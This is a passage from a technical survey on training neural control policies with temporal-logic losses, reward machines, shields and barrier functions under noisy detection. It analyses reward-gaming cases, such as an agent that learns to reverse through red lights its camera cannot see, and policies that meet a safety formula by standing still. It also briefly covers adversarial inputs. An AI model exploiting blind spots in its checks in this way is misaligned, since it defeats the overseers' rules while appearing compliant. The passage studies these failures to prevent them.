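The logic weight had little effect on satisfaction. At 40% noise, both losses gave about 98% to 100% satisfaction at every weight from 0.05 to 0.95, except that the global loss gave 92.4% at its lowest weight. The transformer also improved, from 63.2% without a logic loss to between 95.1% and 99.1% with one. On the other two logs, the LSTM without a logic loss satisfied the formula 90.5% and 79.6% of the time at 40% noise, so a logic loss had less room to improve it.

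Even without a logic loss, the LSTM satisfied the formula far more often than its training data did (58.9% versus 4.4%). Random errors are fairly easy to average out. The Sepsis dataset has 16 activities, so if every wrong label is equally likely, the correct activity keeps 60% of the labels and each wrong one gets less than 3%. A network that picks the most probable activity will then often pick the correct one. Systematic errors would be harder to correct. If hospital staff never recorded a certain blood test, a formula that requires the test would reveal the omission, while more data would not.

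Satisfying the formula more often did not always make the predictions more accurate. Mezini and colleagues also scored how similar each generated continuation was to the real one, based on the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. On Sepsis at 40% noise, the global loss raised the LSTM's similarity from 68.1% to 72.6%, and the local loss raised it to 72.8%. But on BPIC 2013 at the same noise level, the global loss lowered similarity from 91.1% to 81.9%. Reducing the logic weight from 0.25 to 0.15 brought it up to 93.2%. On Sepsis at 10% noise, the global loss with a weight of 0.95 gave perfect satisfaction but cut similarity from 73.9% to 52.2%. A developer should therefore use both measures to choose the weight, because choosing by satisfaction alone would favour the highest weights.

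The experiment also gave the logic losses an unusually good formula. Mezini and colleagues extracted the rules from the test data, keeping each rule that at least 85% of the test sequences satisfied. They then removed every training and test sequence that broke any of these rules, and added the noise afterwards. Every clean sequence therefore satisfied the formula, and the formula contained information about the test data that the baseline did not have. The results show how much a correct formula can help with noisy data, but a formula written from memory by an expert or extracted from the noisy log might help less.

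### False alarms and missed hazards

The event logs already contained the symbols in the formula. A robot usually has to detect the symbols in its formula from sensor data, and the logic loss depends on those detections being correct.

Because the automaton can never leave a failing state, occasional errors about single steps become frequent errors about whole episodes. If a detector wrongly reports a bomb on 1% of safe steps, and its errors are independent, the automaton marks about 39% of safe 50-step traces as violations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% of safe 200-step traces. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the share for 50-step traces to about 5%. The formula F(goal) has the opposite problem, because one false report of a goal makes the automaton accept the trace permanently.

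False alarms can also make a dangerous route look better than a safe one. Suppose the detector gives every safe cell a bomb probability of 0.01. A safe 50-step route to the goal has an acceptance probability of 0.61, while a 10-step shortcut with a 20% chance of hitting a real bomb has one of 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.72. The logic loss is lower for the shortcut because each extra step adds another possible false alarm.

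When a detector misses hazards, the logic loss does not train the policy to avoid them. For example, if a detector finds every bomb except those in shadow, the loss penalises routes across the detected bombs but not the shaded ones. Training then removes only the detected violations, and may even steer the policy through the shadows if those routes are shorter. The measured satisfaction rate can rise to 100% while the agent still hits bombs. To discover this, a developer has to check the finished policy with labels from another source, such as a person or the simulator's own record of bomb positions.

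### Tracking the automaton when propositions are uncertain

Research on reward machines shows how detection errors affect a policy that receives the automaton's state as an input. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three ways to estimate that state:

- **Rounding:** treat each proposition as true if its probability is at least 50%, and run the ordinary automaton.
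- **Independent updates:** keep a probability for each automaton state and update it at every step. This is the same calculation as in the soft automaton.
- **Prediction from history:** train a recurrent network to predict the automaton's state directly from everything the agent has observed.

The policies trained on rewards calculated from the true propositions, which were not available after training. In three of the test environments, the different estimates led to clearly different behaviour:

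| Task | Rounding | Independent updates | Prediction from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig up gold and deliver it | Digs up worthless pyrite and delivers that | Digs in the same place repeatedly | Digs in several places |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through red lights | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Do the kitchen chores, then leave the house | Does the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Does the chores |

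The traffic-light agent learned to reverse through the junction, because its camera faces forward and can't see the light when it reverses. The light is red less than half of the time, so when the agent can't see it, rounding always gives "not red" and the automaton never registers a violation. The agent learned this even though the true reward included a penalty for running red lights, which arrived only when the agent returned home.

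Independent updates fail when the agent can collect the same uncertain evidence more than once. In the gold task, one cell has a 0.3 probability of containing gold. Digging there twice raises the estimated probability of having gold to 0.51, and digging *k* times raises it to 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The true probability stays at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the independent updates count this chance again at every step. After ten steps outside the kitchen, the estimate for each chore is 98%, so the agent has no reason to go in.

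A soft automaton also can't take back probability that it has wrongly moved into a state with no way out. Suppose the agent sees an object that has a 0.5 probability of being a bomb, and the automaton moves half of its probability into the failing state. If the next camera image shows that the object was a puddle, the correct probability of a violation is zero, but the automaton still gives 0.5. Li and colleagues use a similar example to prove that independent updates can't always give the right probabilities when the agent sees only part of the environment, however good the detector is. A network that predicts the automaton's state from the full history can revise its estimate.

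In four environments with eight training runs each, an agent that predicted the automaton state from its history performed about as well as one that always received the true propositions. A policy with memory but no automaton made little progress in any of them. Training the predictor required 2,000 episodes labelled with the correct automaton states for each of the three larger environments. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn from such data, which could easily be true of serious accidents.

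### Learning the automaton from noisy detections

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) had agents learn the reward machine itself from noisy traces. The policy received a probability for each of the machine's states. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the agent's first target was noisy, except in a task where the agent could start with either of two targets, which had two noisy sensors. When these sensors reported a target, they were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, depending on the setting.

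If a sensor's target is rare, the sensor must be very accurate for even 80% of its reports to be correct. Parac and colleagues give the example of a grid with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. If a sensor is 99% accurate on every cell, only 65% of its coffee reports are correct, because many of them come from the 106 cells without coffee. For the office, which is a single cell, the figure is 48%, so rounding this probability at 50% would ignore every office report. For 80% of coffee reports to be correct, the sensor would need to be about 99.5% accurate.

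With this noise, the new method usually did about as well as a policy with a correct, handwritten reward machine. The exception was the task of visiting four locations in order, where one difficult set of maps lowered the method's performance at the 80% level. An earlier method that treats every detection as certain solved the office tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with noisy ones, and did not converge on the four-location task.

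Longer tasks were more sensitive to noise. With reports that were correct 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful trace without errors falls exponentially with the length of the task. If each report independently has an 80% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is 51% for three reports and 33% for five.

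When every relevant sensor in the coffee task was noisy, the learned machine outperformed the correct handwritten one. In the handwritten machine, each false report moves a little more probability into the accepting state. An episode ends once the combined probability of the accepting and rejecting states reaches 0.5, so many episodes ended too early. The learned machine moved probability into the accepting state more slowly. An automaton that is correct for perfect propositions is therefore not always the best one for noisy sensors.

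Detectors trained on data can be much less reliable than these simulated sensors. Parac and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on 1,000 random episodes of the coffee task and scored them with F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The average score was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.59 for the obstacle the agent had to avoid. With these classifiers, neither the learned nor the handwritten machine led to a fully successful policy.

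Both groups gave their agents some reliable information during training. Li and colleagues used the true rewards, and Parac and colleagues assumed the agent always receives accurate signals of when an episode ends and whether it succeeded. A logic loss has no such correction because it calculates its target entirely from the detected propositions, so it rewards the wrong behaviour when the detector is wrong. These results may therefore be better than a logic loss would achieve with the same detector.

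### Changed dynamics, layouts and observations

A correct formula still applies when the environment changes. For example, "never enter a bomb cell" means the same thing on a new map, provided that the labelling function still identifies bombs. But the logic loss acts only during training, so it can't correct a policy that breaks the rule on a map it hasn't seen. If the policy receives the automaton's state as input, that state indicates how much of the task remains, but the policy must still navigate the new map.

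The policies for Ye and colleagues' factory vehicle and Meng and Fan's river ships were trained with temporal logic but failed badly on new layouts. A logic term therefore doesn't prevent such failures. To find out whether it reduces them, researchers would have to train the same network with and without the term and test both versions on the same new layouts.

The kind of formula affects how well a policy handles changed dynamics. A path satisfies the LTLf formula G(¬bomb) equally whether it runs right next to a bomb or ten cells away. Suppose the training environment has no slipping, and the shortest route passes next to bombs for ten steps. The logic loss does not penalize this route, because the agent never hits a bomb on it during training. If the real floor makes the agent slip onto a bomb with probability 0.02 at each of those steps, its chance of staying safe falls from 100% to 82%.

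The satisfaction margin of STL increases with distance from a violation, and under certain assumptions a larger margin guarantees some tolerance. STL calculates the margin by taking minimums, maximums and negatives, so if no value in the basic statements changes by more than ε at any step, the margin changes by at most ε. A robot's distance from a fixed bomb changes by at most the distance the robot moves. So if the rule is about such distances and the margin is 0.3 metres, the robot still satisfies the rule when it is always less than 0.3 metres from its planned position at that time.

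This guarantee is about errors in position, but a disturbance such as wind can cause small errors that add up. Suppose the wind pushes the robot 0.02 metres towards the bomb at every step. What happens to the 0.3-metre margin depends on how the controller reacts:

| Controller | Effect on the robot's position |
|---|---|
| Does not react | Uses up the margin after 15 steps |
| Removes half of the existing error at each step | The error never exceeds 0.04 metres |
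| Overreacts, so that the existing error grows by 10% at each step | Uses up the margin within 10 steps |

The ability to react can therefore matter as much as the margin, which fits the results of Leung and Pavone's car experiment.

The evidence that training for a larger margin helps is more limited. Meng and Fan's network satisfied the driving rules more often when training required a positive margin, but that comparison used the usual conditions, so it doesn't measure tolerance to new ones. Too large a margin can be harmful, as it was for Ye and colleagues' vehicle. In a gap one metre wide between two hazards, a clearance of more than half a metre is impossible, so a policy trained to keep that distance may avoid a usable route. A large average margin can also hide violations, as it did for the drone with the doubled logic loss.

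A position margin does not directly protect against small changes to the policy's inputs, because a neural network can react strongly to them. In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues describe a well-known weakness of neural robot policies: vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to cause errors. Suppose a barely visible change to the camera image can alter a robot's speed by 0.05 metres per second, each step lasts 0.2 seconds, and the robot does not correct its position. An attacker who always pushes the robot towards a bomb can move it 0.3 metres in 30 steps. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it only about 0.05 metres, so a policy that passes a test with random noise may still fail under attack.

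A margin protects against such attacks only if the developer can limit how much a small change in the inputs changes the actions, and how far those changed actions can move the robot. The logic loss provides neither limit. An attacker can also target the detector. If a sticker hides a bomb from the labelling function, the automaton stays out of its failing state, and a policy that relies on the automaton also receives the wrong information.

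### When the formula is wrong or incomplete

If the data and the formula disagree, the logic loss moves the policy towards the formula, whether or not the formula is right. Suppose 90% of recorded agents cross a bridge and the rest take a longer road. Crossing is safe, but someone has mistakenly forbidden it. With the local loss and a logic weight of *w*, the combined loss is lowest when the policy crosses with probability (1 − w) × 0.9:

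| Logic weight | Probability of crossing | What a greedy policy does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Always crosses |
| 0.25 | 0.675 | Always crosses |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | Always takes the road |
| 0.75 | 0.225 | Always takes the road |

A greedy policy ignores the mistaken rule until the weight reaches about 0.44 and follows it completely above that, while a policy that samples its actions changes gradually as the weight increases. The calculation would be the same if the bridge were dangerous and the recorded agents were wrong, so the loss can't be used to distinguish a noisy dataset from a bad rule. In the event-log experiments, every clean sequence satisfied the formula, so any disagreement between the data and the formula came from the added noise.

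Rules with legitimate exceptions cause a milder version of this problem. A rule that 85% of sequences satisfy may describe normal practice, and the other 15% may be emergencies that staff handled correctly. With two such rules, up to 30% of the sequences may break at least one. Mezini and colleagues removed these sequences before training. If a developer leaves them in, the logic loss trains the network to treat emergencies like normal cases. The same can happen when a process changes and the formula still describes the old one. Mezini and colleagues suggest that logical rules could help a model adapt to such changes, but leave testing this to future work.

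An incomplete formula does not directly constrain the behaviour it omits, though it can affect it indirectly. In ColourBomb, a Decision Transformer trained only to avoid bombs often failed to reach a goal, and the drone's logic loss improved its compliance but worsened its task performance. Any requirement the formula omits has to come from the data loss or the reward, and a high logic weight weakens their influence.

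A formula that can be satisfied on most maps may also be impossible to satisfy on one. Suppose every route to the goal on one map crosses a bomb. With a perfect detector, every route has an acceptance probability of zero, so the logic loss can't help the policy choose between them. If the detector misses one of the bombs 5% of the time, crossing that bomb has an acceptance probability of 0.05, while staying safe without reaching the goal still has zero. The logic loss then trains the policy to cross the bomb that the detector is most likely to miss.

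A developer could catch many of these problems before training by running each rule's automaton on the recorded trajectories and looking at examples that break the rule. If most of these examples look like mistakes, the logic loss is likely to help. If they look like sensible behaviour, or if nearly all of them come from one map or one sensor, the rule or the labelling function needs fixing first.

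## Why a training penalty gives no guarantee, and what can be added

A logic loss doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will obey the rule, even if the formula is right, the detector is perfect and conditions never change. Training minimises a weighted sum of averages, and an average can be low even when the policy breaks the rule in some cases. Suppose training covers 100 maps, and the policy always hits a bomb on one of them but obeys the rule on the rest. The average acceptance probability is 0.99, so a global loss pooled over all the maps is only about 0.01. If fixing that map makes the policy's predictions slightly worse on the other 99, the total loss can rise, and training will then leave the violation in place.

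*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that training can settle on a poor local solution and the trained policy can fail from a new starting position or in a new environment.

### When the best policy breaks the rule

Like a penalty for hitting bombs, a fixed weight that is too low can make a violation the best available choice. Suppose a shortcut earns a return of 10 but hits a bomb 30% of the time, while a safe route earns 6 and never hits one. Training maximises

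R + λV

where R is the return, V is the probability of satisfying the formula and λ is the weight on satisfaction. The shortcut scores 10 + 0.7λ and the safe route scores 6 + λ, so the shortcut wins until λ reaches about 13.3. This corresponds to a logic weight of 0.93. Below that value, more training only makes the policy better at taking the shortcut. Doubling all the rewards would double the λ needed, so a weight that works on one task may fail on another. The weight that Ansarifard and colleagues needed on ColourBomb even changed between two versions of their paper.

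Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, prove that a large enough fixed weight always works under one assumption. They study tasks that never end, so their V is a discounted count of visits to accepting states. Their condition is

λ > (r_max − r_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the gap in V between the best policies and all others. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, λ has to exceed 2,000. The assumption is that ε is greater than zero. This can fail if a policy can take a bad action with any probability, however small, because some policies then come arbitrarily close to the best. The assumption is sufficient rather than necessary, but developers usually can't check it, so Shah and colleagues treat λ as a setting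 to tune.

In one of their tests, an agent has to keep visiting red, green and yellow regions while avoiding a blue one. Small purple regions give a reward unrelated to the formula. The results show how a weight that is too low leads the agent to ignore the formula:

| λ | Average visits to an accepting state | Reward from purple regions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

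Raising the weight λ doesn't help if the agent almost never satisfies the formula during exploration. Shah and colleagues also tested a baseline agent that receives a logic reward only when it reaches an accepting state. Even with the best weight from a search, it made no visits to accepting states in any of three environments. When they removed the other reward, which is like making λ infinite, the agent averaged only 0.8, 0.0 and 0.6 visits.

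The paper's own method, CyclER, averaged 2.0, 1.8 and 2.6 visits by rewarding partial progress. It lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state, then scores each episode by the path on which the agent got furthest. For example, an agent that visits red and green but not yellow has completed two of the three transitions on the path red-green-yellow, so it earns two thirds of the reward.

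### A weight that rises with violations

Constrained optimisation replaces the fixed weight with a target. The developer chooses the highest acceptable violation rate, d, and the training code updates λ, now called a multiplier, after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured violation rate − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy violates the rule too often and falls when the policy does better than the target, so the developer doesn't have to guess a weight.

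The update can meet the target on average over training rounds even if the final policy does not. In the shortcut example, suppose d is 10%, η is 10, λ starts at zero and the policy finds the best route for the current λ in every round. Each round on the shortcut raises λ by 2, and each round on the safe route lowers it by 1. After seven rounds, λ reaches 14 and the policy switches to the safe route. It then takes the shortcut in one round out of three. The long-run average violation rate is 10%, but the final policy violates the rule either 30% of the time or never, depending on when training stops.

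Three conditions make the update more reliable:

- **The target is achievable.** If no policy can meet it, λ keeps rising until the task reward hardly matters.
- **The policy keeps up with the multiplier.** If λ changes faster than the policy can adapt, it overshoots. Even with slow changes, training a neural network may not find the best policy for the current λ.
- **The measured violation rate is accurate.** At a true rate of 0.1%, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no violations, so most updates push λ in the wrong direction when the target is stricter than that.

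With a target of zero violations, λ can never fall, because the measured rate can't be negative. Updating λ therefore amounts to searching for a large enough fixed weight. Shah and colleagues suggest doing this manually, with the developer raising λ until the agent reaches the desired logic reward. Their experiments use fixed weights, so they don't show whether automatic updates would work better. Shah and colleagues also point out that most constrained reinforcement learning limits expected violations instead of ruling them out. The safety value in Automaton Constrained Q-Learning has the same weakness.

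### Satisfying the formula without doing anything useful

A policy can have a perfect satisfaction rate because the formula is too weak. It can satisfy G(¬bomb) by standing still or by ending every episode immediately. A robot arm can satisfy "whenever you hold the can, keep it upright" by never picking up the can. If the formula requires a drone to keep its distance only for the first ten seconds, the drone can satisfy it and still crash in the eleventh. A higher penalty weight or multiplier can make this worse, because doing nothing is often the easiest way to avoid violations.

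A developer can detect the problem by running a policy that does nothing and calculating its satisfaction rate. If that rate is 100%, a trained policy with the same rate may not have learned anything. For a rule with a trigger, such as holding the can, the developer should also count how often the trigger occurred. If the robot picked up the can in only 12 of 300 test episodes, the other 288 don't test its ability to keep the can upright.

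The developer can add a goal to the formula so that a policy that stands still no longer satisfies it, or leave the goal to the task reward and report both task success and formula satisfaction.

### What testing can establish

If a policy violates the rule in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A developer who sees no violations in 300 episodes can therefore state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation for this upper limit is 3/n:

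| Episodes without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One violation in 300 episodes raises the limit to about 1.6%. Even a limit of 1% may be too high for a system in wide use, because it allows up to 10,000 violations in a million episodes.

The calculation requires independent episodes drawn from the conditions in which the policy will run. In a deterministic grid, repeated runs of a greedy policy from the same cell count as one test. If the grid has icy cells when the policy is used but had none during testing, the limit doesn't apply.

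Choosing a policy by its test result also weakens that result as evidence. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies that all have a violation rate of 1%, and tests each one in 300 episodes. The chance that at least one policy shows no violations is about 63%. The developer should therefore test the chosen policy again on new episodes.

Random tests are inefficient at finding rare failures. Falsification instead searches for starting positions or disturbances that make the policy break the rule. Manganaris and colleagues describe it as effective at finding bugs but weaker than verification, because a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

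### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that could lead to a violation. It has to look further ahead than one step. If a conveyor belt carries the agent to a bomb, for instance, blocking actions at the end of the belt is too late, so the shield must stop the agent from stepping onto it. For a finite environment, a program can work this out in advance from the product of the environment and the automaton:

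1. Mark every pair of environment state and automaton state in which the automaton has failed.
2. Mark every pair from which all the available actions could lead to a marked pair.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing new to mark.
4. While the agent runs, block any action that could lead to a marked pair.

An agent that starts in an unmarked pair always has at least one permitted action, and the automaton never fails. This guarantee holds for any network and training method, but it requires a correct labelling function and a list of every possible result of each action.

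The method can be too strict in a random environment. If every move on a slippery floor could take the agent in any direction, the program marks the cells next to a bomb as unsafe, then their neighbours, and eventually every cell connected to them. A probabilistic shield instead limits the chance of a violation, but building one also requires the probability of each outcome.

Computation limits shields too. A grid of 100 × 100 cells with a three-state automaton has 30,000 pairs of cell and automaton state, which is easy to handle, but three agents on the same grid raise the count to 3 trillion. A basic shield also can't make the agent reach a goal, because it only keeps it out of failing states.

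### Restricting the output with an automaton

The same kind of check can also enforce goals if there is a time limit. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that generate sequences. It finds the shortest distance from each automaton state to an accepting state, then at each step blocks any symbol that would leave too few steps to reach one.

For reach-while-safe with an end marker, the distance is 2 from q₀ (a goal, then the marker), 1 from q₁ and infinite from q₂. If the sequence is limited to three symbols, the first can be an ordinary cell, because two steps remain for a goal and the marker. A second ordinary cell would leave only one step, so the program blocks it, and the network has to output a goal and then the marker.

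With blocking alone, the goal could be delayed until the last steps and then forced into the sequence. TRIDENT therefore also raises the scores of symbols that bring the automaton closer to acceptance, by larger amounts as fewer steps remain. It uses beam search, which keeps several promising partial sequences instead of one. The method guarantees a satisfying sequence if one fits within the length limit, but not the most probable one, because finding that is NP-hard in general. It needs the full automaton but no retraining.

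In one test, language models had to write a sentence that used given words in a given order. Llama 8B with TRIDENT did so every time, while the much larger GPT-4o and o1 did so 73.9% and 99.8% of the time. On an easier task without the ordering rule, TRIDENT with 64 beams took about half as long as Ctrl-G, an earlier method that also guarantees that the output satisfies the constraint.

TRIDENT also helped a classifier label sequences of clothing images, raising the share with every image labelled correctly from 64.1% to 80.7%. Collura and colleagues built the test set from sequences that satisfied the formula, so the formula ruled out only wrong answers. A less accurate formula would probably help less, as in the event-log experiments.

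These tests used text and images, where the output itself has to satisfy the formula. A policy's output only influences what happens, so forcing a Trajectory Transformer to predict a goal does not make the agent reach one. To restrict a policy in this way, the program needs much the same information as a shield, and it must measure distance in moves, including those needed to get around walls.

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a softer restriction for robots. It changes a robot model's action probabilities as little as possible while ensuring a chosen level of STL satisfaction, and it computes the solution from a formula instead of a slow search. In *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning*, Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor (2024) combine STL with a transformer that plans trajectories. They report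 74.3% higher satisfaction than their baselines, but this figure doesn't show how many plans still broke the rules.

### Barrier functions

Barrier functions apply the idea of a shield to continuous motion. Let h be a robot's distance from a bomb minus the required clearance, so that the robot is safe when h is at least zero. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

This limits how fast the robot can use up its spare distance. With α = 2 per second, a robot with 0.4 metres to spare can approach at up to 0.8 metres per second, and one with 0.1 metres to spare at up to 0.2. The robot slows down as it gets closer to the limit and never crosses it. If the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second with 0.4 metres to spare, solving a small optimisation problem gives the closest permitted action, 0.8 metres per second.

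Li and Belta (2019) added such a filter to a simulated robot in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*. The robot had to visit one of two goals and then a third, stay inside a channel until it finished, and avoid two moving obstacles. An automaton supplied the reward and determined which regions the filter blocked at each stage. With the filter, the robot never left the channel, even during training. Without it, the robot was penalized for leaving and learned to do so less often.

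The filter could not prevent collisions with the obstacles because it had no model of how they moved. Without the filter, the robot kept further from the obstacles because it could leave the channel. Enforcing one rule can therefore make another requirement harder to meet.

A barrier can also enforce "eventually" if its limit changes over time. Suppose a robot starts 5 metres from the centre of a goal region with a radius of 0.5 metres and must arrive within two seconds. The barrier can allow a distance of 6 metres from the centre at the start and reduce this steadily to just under 0.5 metres by the deadline. A robot that stays within this shrinking circle will reach the goal in time.

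Liu and colleagues build such barriers into the policy as its last layer, using a design called BarrierNet. The layer solves the optimisation problem at every step and provides a gradient, so the barriers can be trained along with the rest of the network. Training can adjust their properties, including how quickly each circle shrinks and how strict each barrier is, which α controls in the example. The network is trained to achieve a large STL margin and to keep the barriers from conflicting with each other or with the robot's limits.

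Liu and colleagues show simulated paths from ten random starting positions for a robot that had to reach two regions on time and avoid two obstacles. Several paths crossed an obstacle with a plain network. Several also did with a BarrierNet layer whose strictness stayed constant during each run, but none did when the strictness could change during the run. Ten successes are encouraging, but they alone can't rule out a violation rate of up to 26%.

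The failures with constant strictness occurred despite BarrierNet's proof that its policies satisfy the formula. The proof assumes that the controller acts continuously and that the optimisation problem always has a solution. The real controller updates every 0.1 seconds, and training encourages solvable problems but does not guarantee them. If α were 12 in the bomb example, a robot with 0.4 metres to spare could move at 4.8 metres per second for the 0.1 seconds between updates and end up 0.08 metres past the limit.

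BarrierNet also needs the robot's equations of motion, and it supports only some STL formulas. It excludes "or", "until" and nested temporal operators, and it restricts the shapes of the regions that the robot must reach or avoid.

### Verifying the trained network

Shields and barriers correct a policy while it runs, whereas verification aims to prove beforehand that the policy will satisfy the formula. Manganaris and colleagues explain that model checking explores every possible execution of a finite model and either confirms the formula or returns a counterexample. In a small grid where moves always succeed and only the starting position varies, running a greedy policy once from each possible start is enough to verify it.

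Continuous environments have infinitely many starting positions, so a verifier checks a whole region of them at once. It bounds the network's actions across that region, then uses a model of the dynamics to bound the next positions. If it repeats this for the entire episode and the position bounds never touch a bomb, the policy is safe from every position in the starting region.

The bounds have to include every position the robot could reach, but they often include others as well. If a network calculates x − x for x between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors can accumulate. If the bounds start 0.1 metres wide and grow by 10% at each step, they are almost 12 metres wide after 50 steps. The bounds may then overlap a bomb that the robot would never touch, and the verifier can't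 determine whether the policy is safe.

A proof covers only the modelled environment, so it doesn't protect against an icy patch the model omits or a detector that misses bombs. For policies that use cameras, the developer must also describe mathematically which images the robot might see, which is much harder than specifying a range of positions.

### Combining training and enforcement

Supporters of training policies to obey constraints, including Ansarifard and colleagues, argue that this approach works offline, doesn't need a known model of the environment, and can handle goals as well as safety rules. It also adds no computation at run time. Supporters of enforcement point to its guarantees. Collura and colleagues say that losses "nudge" a network towards a rule, while restricting its outputs can guarantee compliance.

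A developer can add a shield to a policy that learned offline, so offline training isn't a reason to avoid enforcement. A stronger objection is that a shield needs a model of the environment. A learned model that is wrong about 1% of moves may be good enough for a logic loss, since most of the gradients still point in a useful direction. But a shield based on the same model could allow a fatal move if the model is wrong about that move. Without a reliable model, the developer can still use a logic loss and test the policy, but a shield can't guarantee that the policy will obey the constraints in the real environment.

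The two approaches can also work together. A policy that rarely tries to break the rule should need fewer corrections, which should leave it freer to complete its task. Li and Belta provide some evidence that training affects how well enforcement works. They kept the filter on in all 20 evaluation trials, and robots trained with it succeeded more often than robots trained without it. The second group had sometimes learned to reach goals or avoid obstacles by leaving the channel, so they were more likely to get stuck at its edge when the filter stopped them.

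The results of Liu and colleagues also support this. When they used barriers with randomly chosen settings and no training, the robot reached the first region but not the second. Training the network and barriers together led to much larger margins.

Neither study measured how often the barriers changed the policy's actions, so it is unclear whether training reduces the need for them. Both also varied whether enforcement was present during training, which is different from adding a logic loss. Training with a filter could increase the number of corrections, because a policy that never experiences the results of a violation may learn to rely on the filter. A direct test would train the same network with and without a logic loss, add the same shield to both, and compare blocked actions per episode and task success rates.
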